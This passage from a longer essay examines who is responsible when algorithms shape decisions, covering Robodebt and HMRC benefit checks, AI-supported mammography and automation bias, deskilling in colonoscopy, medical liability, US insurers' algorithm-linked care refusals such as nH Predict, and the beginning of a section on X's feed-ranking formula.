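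The Australian government has paid far more than HMRC did. In a class action settlement that a court approved in 2021, it agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, as well as refunding the money it had collected and cancelling the outstanding debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after the victims' lawyers used evidence from the Royal Commission to reopen the case. The payments were a recognition that the government had been in the wrong, but they did not establish which officials were to blame.

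### Two officials and no prosecution

In a sealed section of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), a federal body that can compel witnesses to answer questions. The NACC at first declined to investigate, then reconsidered and began in April 2025. Its investigators heard from more than 40 witnesses. In March 2026, the NACC's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced its findings that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

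One of the two was Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services. The commission found that in 2015 he intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services while they prepared the submission to Cabinet. The other was Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services. The commission found that in 2017 she intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government and was then examining the scheme.

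The National Anti-Corruption Commission referred neither official to prosecutors. It said it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, because criminal courts cannot use key admissions and statements from its investigation. Its findings are not criminal convictions. The investigation helped the public learn what the two officials had done, but it also made it harder to punish them. The Dutch parliamentary committee had left some questions unasked to avoid this difficulty.

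The investigation was also limited to specific events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, and to whether the six people had acted corruptly. An official can run an unlawful scheme carelessly, or avoid asking whether it is lawful, without being corrupt. The finding about the other four therefore leaves open whether they deserve blame for conduct short of corruption. In one of the events examined, in 2018, the head of the Department of Human Services raised concerns with the department's chief lawyer about whether the scheme was lawful, and the debts continued for more than a year afterwards.

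### Which of the two left a real gap

Neither scheme used a machine that learned, so neither is an example of the gap Matthias described. Anyone who knew Robodebt's rule could have worked out Priya's debt on paper and seen that it was wrong. Some officials lacked important knowledge, but when one person keeps a fact from another, much of the responsibility for the resulting mistake passes to the person who withheld it. The Ombudsman might have pressed for changes in 2017 if Wilson had given him an accurate account. Robodebt involved many people over several years, and it would be wrong to blame two of them for all of it, but identifiable people behind it knew things that others needed to know.

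HMRC's case is closer to a real gap, though only in part. The best candidate is the five-year search period, which nobody chose or noticed. An eligible mother who lost her benefit because of a holiday four years earlier cannot point to anyone who decided to look back that far. But someone could have compared the dates on the first batch of matches with those used in the pilot, and if the scheme had had an owner, that would probably have been somebody's job. The employment check is a plainer case of the problem of many hands. Several people chose to move it, knowing what it was for, and only their names and individual shares in the decision are missing.

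In January 2026 HMRC made one of its directorates responsible for the process, and it has since set up a working group, led by a director, to oversee checks of this kind. Marks wrote in September that the scheme would save less than the £350 million originally forecast. HMRC is proposing to make up some of the difference by searching a longer period for absences, with safeguards for parents whose time abroad came before their claim.

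## Doctors who work with diagnostic AI

HMRC's temporary staff had the final say on each suspension but little experience. A radiologist who reads a breast scan with the help of AI has years of training, can see the whole image and has the authority to disagree with the AI. If having the final say is ever enough to make a decision one's own, it should be enough for the radiologist.

### One reader or two

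European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. Many countries don't have enough radiologists to keep doing this. A Swedish trial called MASAI, which enrolled almost 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022, tested whether software could decide which scans need a second reader. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure.

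1. The software gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that score 10 go to two radiologists and the rest go to one.
2. The radiologist sees the score and reads the scan. If the score is 8 or more, the software then shows marks on the areas it rates as suspicious.
3. The software flags roughly the riskiest 1% of scans. The trial told radiologists to recall these women for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false.
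4. The radiologist decides whether to recall the woman, or refers a difficult scan to a meeting where two radiologists decide together.

The radiologist makes the final decision on recall, but the software's score determines whether a second radiologist reads the images, unless the first asks for a meeting. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, 92% of those in the AI group had a score of 9 or less and therefore a single reader.

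Suppose Karin has a small tumour and her scan scores 4. The radiologist sees no marks, and he knows that cancer is very unlikely at that score (radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 women who scored 1 to 7, about one in 5,000). He clears her after a few seconds. That was his decision, and he could have made a different one. But the people who designed the procedure removed the colleague who might have corrected him, and they chose to show him a score that lowered his expectation of finding cancer.

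Lång and colleagues write that they showed radiologists the AI's risk score "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They hoped that knowing the risk would help radiologists raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

The radiologists often overruled the software, however. It flagged 490 scans as extra high risk, and they recalled only 189 of the women, 136 of whom had cancer. They turned down the other 301, about three in five, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Unlike the official at the invented benefits agency, who had never refused a match, they seem to have been judging each case for themselves. The refusals are good evidence of that, although they don't show that every refusal was right.

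### When the suggestion is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In the best-known radiology experiment on it, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors choose the next step. A rating of 3 usually leads to another scan in a few months, and a 4 to a biopsy.

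Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 ratings wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
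| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average but still got most of the planted cases wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow the system when it suggested too high a rating.

These figures don't show how often radiologists would make errors in a real clinic. The critical review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so we don't know how the same radiologists would have done without one. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and a radiologist might become suspicious of software that is wrong so often, or might find a much rarer error harder to catch.

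A newer experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, makes the missing comparison by having nine readers assess the same 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without the marks and only 23% with them. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. With only 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence that experts are immune. Perhaps an expert can examine a marked spot and dismiss it, whereas a suggested rating on a scale gives her nothing definite to check.

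The bias is also hard to measure. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts an answer as biased if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake unaided.

A doctor's reasons for changing her mind matter to the question of agency. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainees for theirs. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as to say that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. A trainee who looks again and sees a lump has judged for herself, while one who becomes surer without looking again is relying on the software, and the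 signed report does not show which happened.

This complicates the knowledge condition. If most experienced radiologists would accept the same wrong rating in the same conditions, one radiologist's mistake does little to show that she was careless or should have known better, even though she had the evidence in front of her. Some of the responsibility then belongs to whoever chose how and when to show her the suggestion.

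### Whether doctors lose the skill to disagree

A doctor can overrule software only if she can still do the work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI program for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the program arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after.

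This was an observational study. The researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or avoid it, so anything else that changed in those months could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. A heavier workload is one other possible cause, because doctors find less when they are hurried. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI.

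A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. The experienced doctors' rate changed little (28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%). After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the phase before AI and the phase after it.

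The trial could have missed a loss of skill because the inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first phase and the last. Three of the seven also did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. The results are compatible with a modest decline.

Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers checked their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when a detection program was running. That sounds more like a habit of looking less carefully than a loss of knowledge, and a hospital might prevent it by having doctors regularly work without the program.

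Training is a separate matter because beginners have no existing skill to lose. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. But they compared only six doctors, using past records.

### More cancers found with less reading

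The MASAI trial gives the strongest evidence in favour of the software, because it assigned women at random. The cancer and workload figures come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added data on *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screening. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and some are ones that a radiologist missed.

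| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Number of readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers, which is 338 ÷ (338 + 82) for the AI group. Radiologists in that group found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and practically the same rate of false alarms.

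The result for interval cancers needs more caution. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported fewer missed cancers, 82 with AI and 93 without, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they did fairly narrowly. The trial showed that the new procedure was not much worse on this measure, but left open whether it is better.

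The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found afterwards. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Hernström and colleagues reported 23 more cancers in the AI group that had not spread beyond the milk ducts, the type where overtreatment is the main worry, but none of the increase was in the lowest grade, which is the least likely to become dangerous.

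Karin could reasonably say that she doesn't care who judges her scan, as long as somebody finds the tumour. I think she would be mostly right.

A doctor's judgement matters to patients mainly because it leads to better care, so a radiologist who insisted on working without AI to protect her agency would have her priorities wrong.

But the good results partly depend on the radiologists' judgement, even though they seem to make it dispensable. The 16 radiologists in the trial were mostly very experienced, and they rejected 301 of the software's strongest alarms. Nobody knows what the results would be after ten years in which new radiologists had always worked with scores. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead to over-reliance. Software also changes, and they say that any clinic using it needs a system to monitor its performance.

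Other designs keep more of the doctor's independence. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Any scan the AI rated above a set risk went to a joint meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI can't influence the radiologists' first opinions, but two of them still have to read every scan, so a hospital short of radiologists misses out on the main saving of their time.

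### Following advice that nobody can inspect

A radiologist can see the area the software has marked, but she can't find out why it scored a scan 9 rather than 6. Critics fear that people who follow such software's advice give up some of their agency, because they can't tell when the advice is wrong. Karpova (2025), in *Algorithmic Authority and Moral Responsibility*, argues that a doctor may remain the formal decision-maker while recommendations, interface design, fear of liability and lack of time shape the decision. Karpova concludes that the real agent is the combination of doctor and machine. That may describe the process well, but it leaves the patient with no one to hold to an explanation.

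Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, replies that we already depend on reasoning we can't check. Few patients could judge the research behind their doctor's advice, and following that advice does not make them less free. He calls this a division of deliberative labour. A child who obeys her parents and stays away from the stove avoids a burn just as well as one who understands heat. He calls the first child's behaviour mere conformity and the second's knowing conformity. He argues that mere conformity often lets people achieve more than they could by working everything out themselves.

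Relying on diagnostic software is partly like relying on a trusted colleague. A radiologist who accepts a second reader's opinion usually relies on the colleague's record, much as she might rely on the software's. But she can ask the colleague what he saw. Ferreira accepts this difference, and says that an exchange of reasons is not feasible with the most complex algorithms. He also denies that the software's makers are blameless just because it learned from data, since they chose the data, the goal and the software's role.

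His defence assumes that the process works, and he thinks we can judge that only by its results. A radiologist is badly placed to do this, because if she wrongly clears Karin, she may not find out for two years, or ever. But the hospital can count interval cancers across thousands of women, as the MASAI researchers did. It therefore seems reasonable for a doctor to follow a score she can't inspect if someone is checking the outcomes. If nobody is, following it seems reckless, and most of the fault lies with the hospital.

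### Who is liable

In most legal systems, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence must show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the harm. Software that only advises does not change the test. The doctor who signed the report is still the obvious person to sue, and a hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees. Lång and colleagues see an advantage in their procedure because leaving the final decision to radiologists satisfies established medical and legal requirements, whereas the legal position of AI working alone is uncertain.

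Patients can also sue the maker if the software was defective, but the maker can argue that its product only provided advice. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 2026, expressly cover software and do not require proof of negligence. Patients will still have to show a defect, and one missed tumour doesn't prove a defect in a program that is known to miss some.

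Few courts have ruled on doctors' liability when they use AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults a story in which a patient was harmed. Participants judged the doctor more favourably if he had accepted the AI's advice to give standard care than if he had rejected it. When the AI advised unusual treatment, he gained no similar benefit from rejecting the advice.

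Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, looked more directly at disagreement between radiologists and AI. In one scenario, a radiologist misses a brain bleed. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the scenario didn't mention AI, compared with about 73% when the AI had spotted the bleed and 50% when it had also missed it. Participants were more forgiving of a radiologist who had overruled the AI if they learned that half of its alarms were false.

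People who read a short story and answer alone may not decide as a jury would after hearing experts and arguing for days. Still, the results suggest that doctors have an unhealthy incentive to defer to the software. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman because the software raised an alarm is unlikely to be sued, while one who wrongly overrules it leaves a record that a lawyer can show to a jury. Each of the 301 refusals in MASAI would carry that risk. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggested that doctors who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to automation bias. Accountability could have the opposite effect if doctors mainly fear being caught disagreeing with the software.

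Some makers have accepted liability because no doctor reads the result. Since 2018 American clinics have been able to use a system called IDx-DR, now LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. A family doctor's assistant takes the pictures, and the software decides whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. The maker, Digital Diagnostics, says that it takes responsibility for the diagnosis and carries malpractice insurance. This seems fair, as a family doctor who can't interpret the photographs would otherwise become a moral crumple zone. In the trial that led to its approval, the system detected the disease in about 87% of the patients who had it, so the company has accepted liability knowing that the system will miss some patients.

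In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which AI from a company called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. The AI can't start a new treatment, and the trial excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software works alone in that class. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

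Renewing a prescription looks routine, and a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets because she can't get an appointment is in danger. But a doctor renewing a prescription sometimes notices that the patient has lost weight or seems confused, while the software has only the patient's answers to its questions. If it renews a drug that has begun to damage someone's kidneys, the insurer may pay, and the state and the company can both explain why they allowed the trial, but no doctor will have seen that patient and judged that she should keep taking the drug.

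## Health insurers that use algorithms to refuse care

American health insurers employ doctors to decide, usually without meeting the patient, whether to pay for care that another doctor has recommended. In lawsuits against several large insurers, patients say that software made these decisions and that the insurers' doctors did little more than sign them.

### How an insurer reviews a request

Most of the evidence concerns Medicare Advantage, the private plans that over 30 million older Americans have chosen instead of traditional Medicare, the government's own insurance. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer gains when it spends less on care. Traditional Medicare mostly reviews claims after treatment, but private plans often require *prior authorisation*, the insurer's agreement to pay before treatment. In 2022 these plans received more than 46 million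 such requests and refused 7.4% of them in full or in part, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

A hospital or doctor sends the insurer a request with the patient's records. Software may approve it immediately or pass it to nurses and doctors. Insurers say their software can only approve requests and that a doctor must make any final refusal on medical grounds. If the insurer agrees to pay for a stay in a nursing facility, it can later decide that the patient no longer needs to be there. Patients can appeal to the insurer, then to an independent reviewer and eventually to a federal judge, but in 2022 they appealed fewer than one in ten refusals.

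Software that can only approve requests may still lead to more refusals. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare, the largest of these insurers, tested a program that approved some requests and left the rest to staff. According to minutes the subcommittee obtained, reviews became faster and refusals increased because staff found evidence that earlier reviewers had missed. That may have been an improvement, but a reviewer who knows the software did not approve a request also has a reason to doubt the request before opening the file.

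Someone also has to choose the software's objective, as the IRS did with its audits. CVS, another large insurer, tested a model designed to maximise approvals and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests that the company thought should be refused.

### A forecast of 16.6 days

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealthcare's parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought in 2020. STAT, the health news site that exposed the program in 2023, reported that it takes in details such as the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities. It compares them with a database of about six million earlier patients and produces an expected number of days.

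One patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019 was forecast to need 16.6 days of care. The patient's lawyer told the Senate that naviHealth refused to pay for any more care on the 17th day.

Such a forecast is based on what happened to similar people, some of whom will have needed much longer stays than it predicts. It may also repeat insurers' past decisions. If some earlier patients went home because their insurers had stopped paying, the program would predict that similar patients need only short stays.

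A refusal on the predicted day could be a coincidence, so naviHealth's instructions to its staff matter. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, describes internal documents that set a 2023 target under which staff had to keep patients' stays within 1% of the projected days or risk discipline. On a forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to an employee's average, she could have let one patient stay longer by sending another home early, but she would still have had little freedom overall.

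UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. In The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth's $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors* (2026), it added that the algorithm does not dictate how long patients can stay in a facility. By this account, the program is a guide to the care a patient is likely to need, and doctors decide what the plan covers. That could be true even if the forecast had a large effect, because an employee under pressure to meet the target might recommend ending a stay and a doctor might simply agree.

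### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed and paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. In November 2023 his estate and other plaintiffs sued in a federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the company had used the nH Predict algorithm to refuse care in breach of its insurance agreements.

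The judge dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims because federal law overrides them, but he let the contract claims proceed. UnitedHealthcare had told members in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court therefore has to determine whether a physician who approves a refusal has actually decided anything, which is also a central question about human agency.

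UnitedHealth wanted the first stage of the case to cover only whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, a magistrate judge rejected that limit and ordered the company to hand over documents about the program's purpose, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, its AI review board's oversight, and how it paid and assessed the staff who recommend care. UnitedHealth may keep the source code and underlying data secret, but the staff's incentives would reveal more than the code about how much freedom the staff had.

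UnitedHealth objected that the request for the names of the program's developers rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The magistrate judge left that dispute for later in the case. The company also said that thousands of employees had been involved in decisions to end coverage, so even if the plaintiffs win, it may be hard to determine which individuals were responsible.

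The case has not reached trial. In August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence based on the rule that courts should not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. According to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs want compensation for overpaying for their insurance, given the company's alleged conduct. Delay is a serious problem for people in their position. Three of the eight plaintiffs in the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) were estates of people who had died, and in July 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers filed *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) to replace a fourth, William Hull, with his executors.

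### What the refusal rates can show

Senate investigators asked UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS how often they refused post-acute care, which is care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility or a long-term hospital after an illness or injury. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS refused it about three times as often as they refused requests in general, and Humana over 16 times as often. There was also a large change at UnitedHealthcare that its overall rate did not show.

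| UnitedHealthcare's refusals | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Admission to a skilled nursing facility | 1.4% | 12.6% |

UnitedHealth had a financial reason to prefer cheaper care. In traditional Medicare, the average nursing-facility stay cost about $14,650 in 2022, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home visits. But the refusal figures don't show that nH Predict caused the increase in post-acute refusals. UnitedHealth told the court that it began using the program in July 2019. Most of the increase came after 2020, when the company was moving this work to naviHealth and introducing other software. The subcommittee called the refusal figures troubling whether software or people had made the decisions.

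Later figures also suggest that the program cannot fully explain the refusals. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth refused 73% of requests for long-term hospitals and 68% of those for rehabilitation facilities. Yet UnitedHealth told the court in a sworn statement that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either. If that is right, naviHealth can refuse many requests without it.

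The best-known number in the Lokken case, a "90% error rate", comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90% of the refusals patients challenged were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are correct, then for every 10,000 patients refused care, 20 appealed and 18 won. The 90% is therefore the success rate of appeals, not the error rate of all refusals. It reveals little about the other 9,980 patients, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

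Federal inspectors have since published better figures, although these cover admission to nursing facilities and not the length of stays. In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found that patients and their doctors appealed 18% of refusals of admission across 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals, and 97% of the appealed refusals that naviHealth had issued. If patients appealed naviHealth's refusals at the average rate, insurers reversed about 17 in every 100, and the 82 that weren't appealed went unchecked. In an earlier audit of a sample of refusals of all kinds from 2019, the inspector general found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's rules.

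A successful appeal does not fully repair the harm. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, the first refusal delayed care by five to six days on average.

Insurers could also lower the reversal rate without treating most patients any better. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to spot cases that patients were likely to appeal. The group's stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier. But if staff took extra care only with those cases, patients who were too ill or confused to appeal would gain nothing.

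### What a one-second signature shows

Cigna, another insurer, faces a lawsuit over PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), which checks whether a treatment matches the patient's diagnosis. The plaintiffs allege that it let Cigna's doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna is contesting the case. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked a California court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. A single doctor could refuse one claim from each of them in about 21 working weeks at one claim a second, compared with about 250 years at ten minutes a claim.

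If the allegation is true, the doctors cannot have read the patients' files. Their signatures would still show that a licensed doctor was involved and could have declined to sign, but not that the doctor thought the treatment was unnecessary for that patient. A doctor knows whether she has read a file, so she is answerable for signing a refusal without reading it. Signing without reading goes further than automation bias, because the doctor has not looked at the evidence at all.

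A doctor who signs refusals in batches could argue that she made the decision earlier. Suppose she has studied a blood test and concluded that it is useless for people with a certain diagnosis. She could then refuse a thousand claims for it without reconsidering each time. She would have exercised her agency when she approved the rule, and we could trace each refusal to that choice. The defence fails if she never examined the rule, or if reading a patient's file would have shown her a second illness that made the test worthwhile.

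Speed is therefore suspicious but not conclusive. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial could also clear a scan quickly, but they had looked at it and often overruled the software. Cigna could strengthen its case by showing how often its doctors rejected the software's suggestion, and what happened to the doctors who often did.

### Whether UnitedHealth launders its agency

The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, use the term *agency laundering* for obscuring one's own responsibility behind a technology or process so that others cannot demand an account. In their example, a university department chair wants to abolish a subject. He has the power to do it himself, but he appoints a committee whose members he knows will vote to abolish it. When colleagues complain, he tells them it was the committee's decision.

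Their definition has five conditions, all of which must hold. Applied to UnitedHealth and nH Predict, they come out as follows.

1. *The agent is morally responsible for some area of decisions.* UnitedHealth decides what its plans will pay for and promised its members that clinicians would make those decisions, so this is hard to dispute.
2. *The agent ensures that some other process, person or organisation helps to cause the results.* UnitedHealth gave this work to naviHealth, whose staff use nH Predict. The program only has to be part of the explanation for a refusal. It could therefore meet this condition even if, as the company says, it does not decide coverage, but the plaintiffs still have to show that it had an effect.
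3. *The agent presents that process as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.* Notes in a 2022 company presentation describe staff using nH Predict to determine the "optimal" placement for a patient. UnitedHealth told the Senate investigators that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the program decided admissions. But the company also defends its use of the program as appropriate, which implies that the forecasts are reliable enough to guide care.
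4. *This obscures how far the agent itself caused the results.* If managers punished staff for departing from the forecast, those managers helped to decide when patients' cover ended. A family who saw only a forecast and a doctor's approval would not know that. Whether this condition holds depends on how the reported target worked and what the company told families.
5. *As a result, the agent fails to account properly for what happened.* Lokken's family could reasonably ask why payment stopped after 19 days. "He no longer needs skilled care" is a proper answer if a doctor reached that conclusion from his records. It is a false one if he had simply reached the end of his projected stay.

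The charge is plausible but unproven. The public evidence supports the first three conditions fairly well, but the last two depend on documents that the plaintiffs are still trying to obtain.

The case also differs from the usual form of laundering, in which a company blames its software. When journalists found that Facebook let advertisers target anti-Semitic users, the company said that algorithms had generated the categories. UnitedHealth instead says that its doctors make the decisions. Rubel and colleagues point out that people can also serve to launder agency, as the committee did for the chair. If the reported target left staff with little choice, a doctor's signature would serve the same purpose, and the doctor might become a moral crumple zone.

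### Evidence that would clear the company

Rubel and colleagues describe a second chair, who also knows how the committee will vote but appoints it because he believes in democratic decisions. He isn't laundering anything, because he only has to explain his decision to delegate, and he can do so honestly. They also defend a Wisconsin court that let judges consult risk scores when sentencing, because the court required judges to have independent reasons for the sentence.

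UnitedHealth could make a similar defence if its records contained independent reasons for ending cover. The most useful evidence would be a comparison between the day each patient's cover ended and the day nH Predict had projected. If doctors often extended stays beyond the forecast when patients recovered slowly, and colleagues who recommended extensions suffered no penalty, the program was probably only a guide. If cover usually ended on the projected day regardless of the patient's condition, the company's account would be hard to believe.

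Patients' files should also contain medical reasons specific to each person, preferably written before the doctor saw the forecast. The company could show that the 1% target never existed, or that the target measured the accuracy of the forecasts and had no effect on anyone's pay or job. The staff assessments that the court ordered the company to produce may settle this.

This evidence would clear UnitedHealth of laundering, but not necessarily of refusing too much care. An insurer that announced it stops paying on the projected day, and defended the policy to anyone who asked, would still be breaking Medicare's rules.

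### Rules that require a clinician

Medicare's rules for private plans changed in January 2024. A plan must cover the same basic care as traditional Medicare, and it can apply its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. In a memo that February, officials explained that a plan may use software to predict the length of a stay, but it must consider the patient's condition and may not end care based on the prediction alone.

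California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a doctor or another qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary. Insurers may still use software in their reviews, but it must use the patient's own medical history and cannot rely solely on group data. Without these limits on software, an insurer could comply by hiring a clinician to sign decisions very quickly.

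Regulators also need data to enforce such rules. UnitedHealthcare's overall refusal rate barely changed while its refusals of nursing care rose ninefold, so anyone who saw only the overall rate would have missed the increase. The subcommittee recommended that Medicare collect refusal rates for each type of care and audit insurers whose rates rise sharply. The inspector general has since asked for data on individual requests, including which contractor handled them.

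In January 2026, traditional Medicare began a six-year trial of AI-assisted prior authorisation, called WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies review requests for treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and nerve-stimulating implants. According to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), Medicare says that licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay.

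The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alleges that the trial has produced inappropriately high refusal rates. In March 2026 it sued for records of the system's design, safeguards and performance, saying that Medicare had not answered its request for them. Records of how often the clinicians disagree with the software would be especially useful, because clinicians who are required to make the decision could still simply follow the software.

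## News feeds ranked by algorithm

Nobody at a social media company approves the order in which a particular person sees the news, whereas an insurer's doctor signs each refusal. There are too many users and posts for anyone to do so. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, about 42 million people use X (formerly Twitter) each day and write some 400 million posts, but each person reads only a few hundred, which software picks. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues note in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026) that a quarter of American adults call social media their main news source, so for many people the software is also picking the news.

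### How a post reaches the top

The software first removes clearly illegal posts. It then gathers posts that the user might see, some from accounts they follow and often some from strangers. Finally, it ranks them.

To do that, it estimates how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways. In April 2023 Twitter predicted ten kinds of reaction, including reposting, replying, watching a video and lingering on a post for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. With three kinds of reaction, the formula is:

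score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (repost weight × chance of a repost) + (reply weight × chance of a reply)

X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026).

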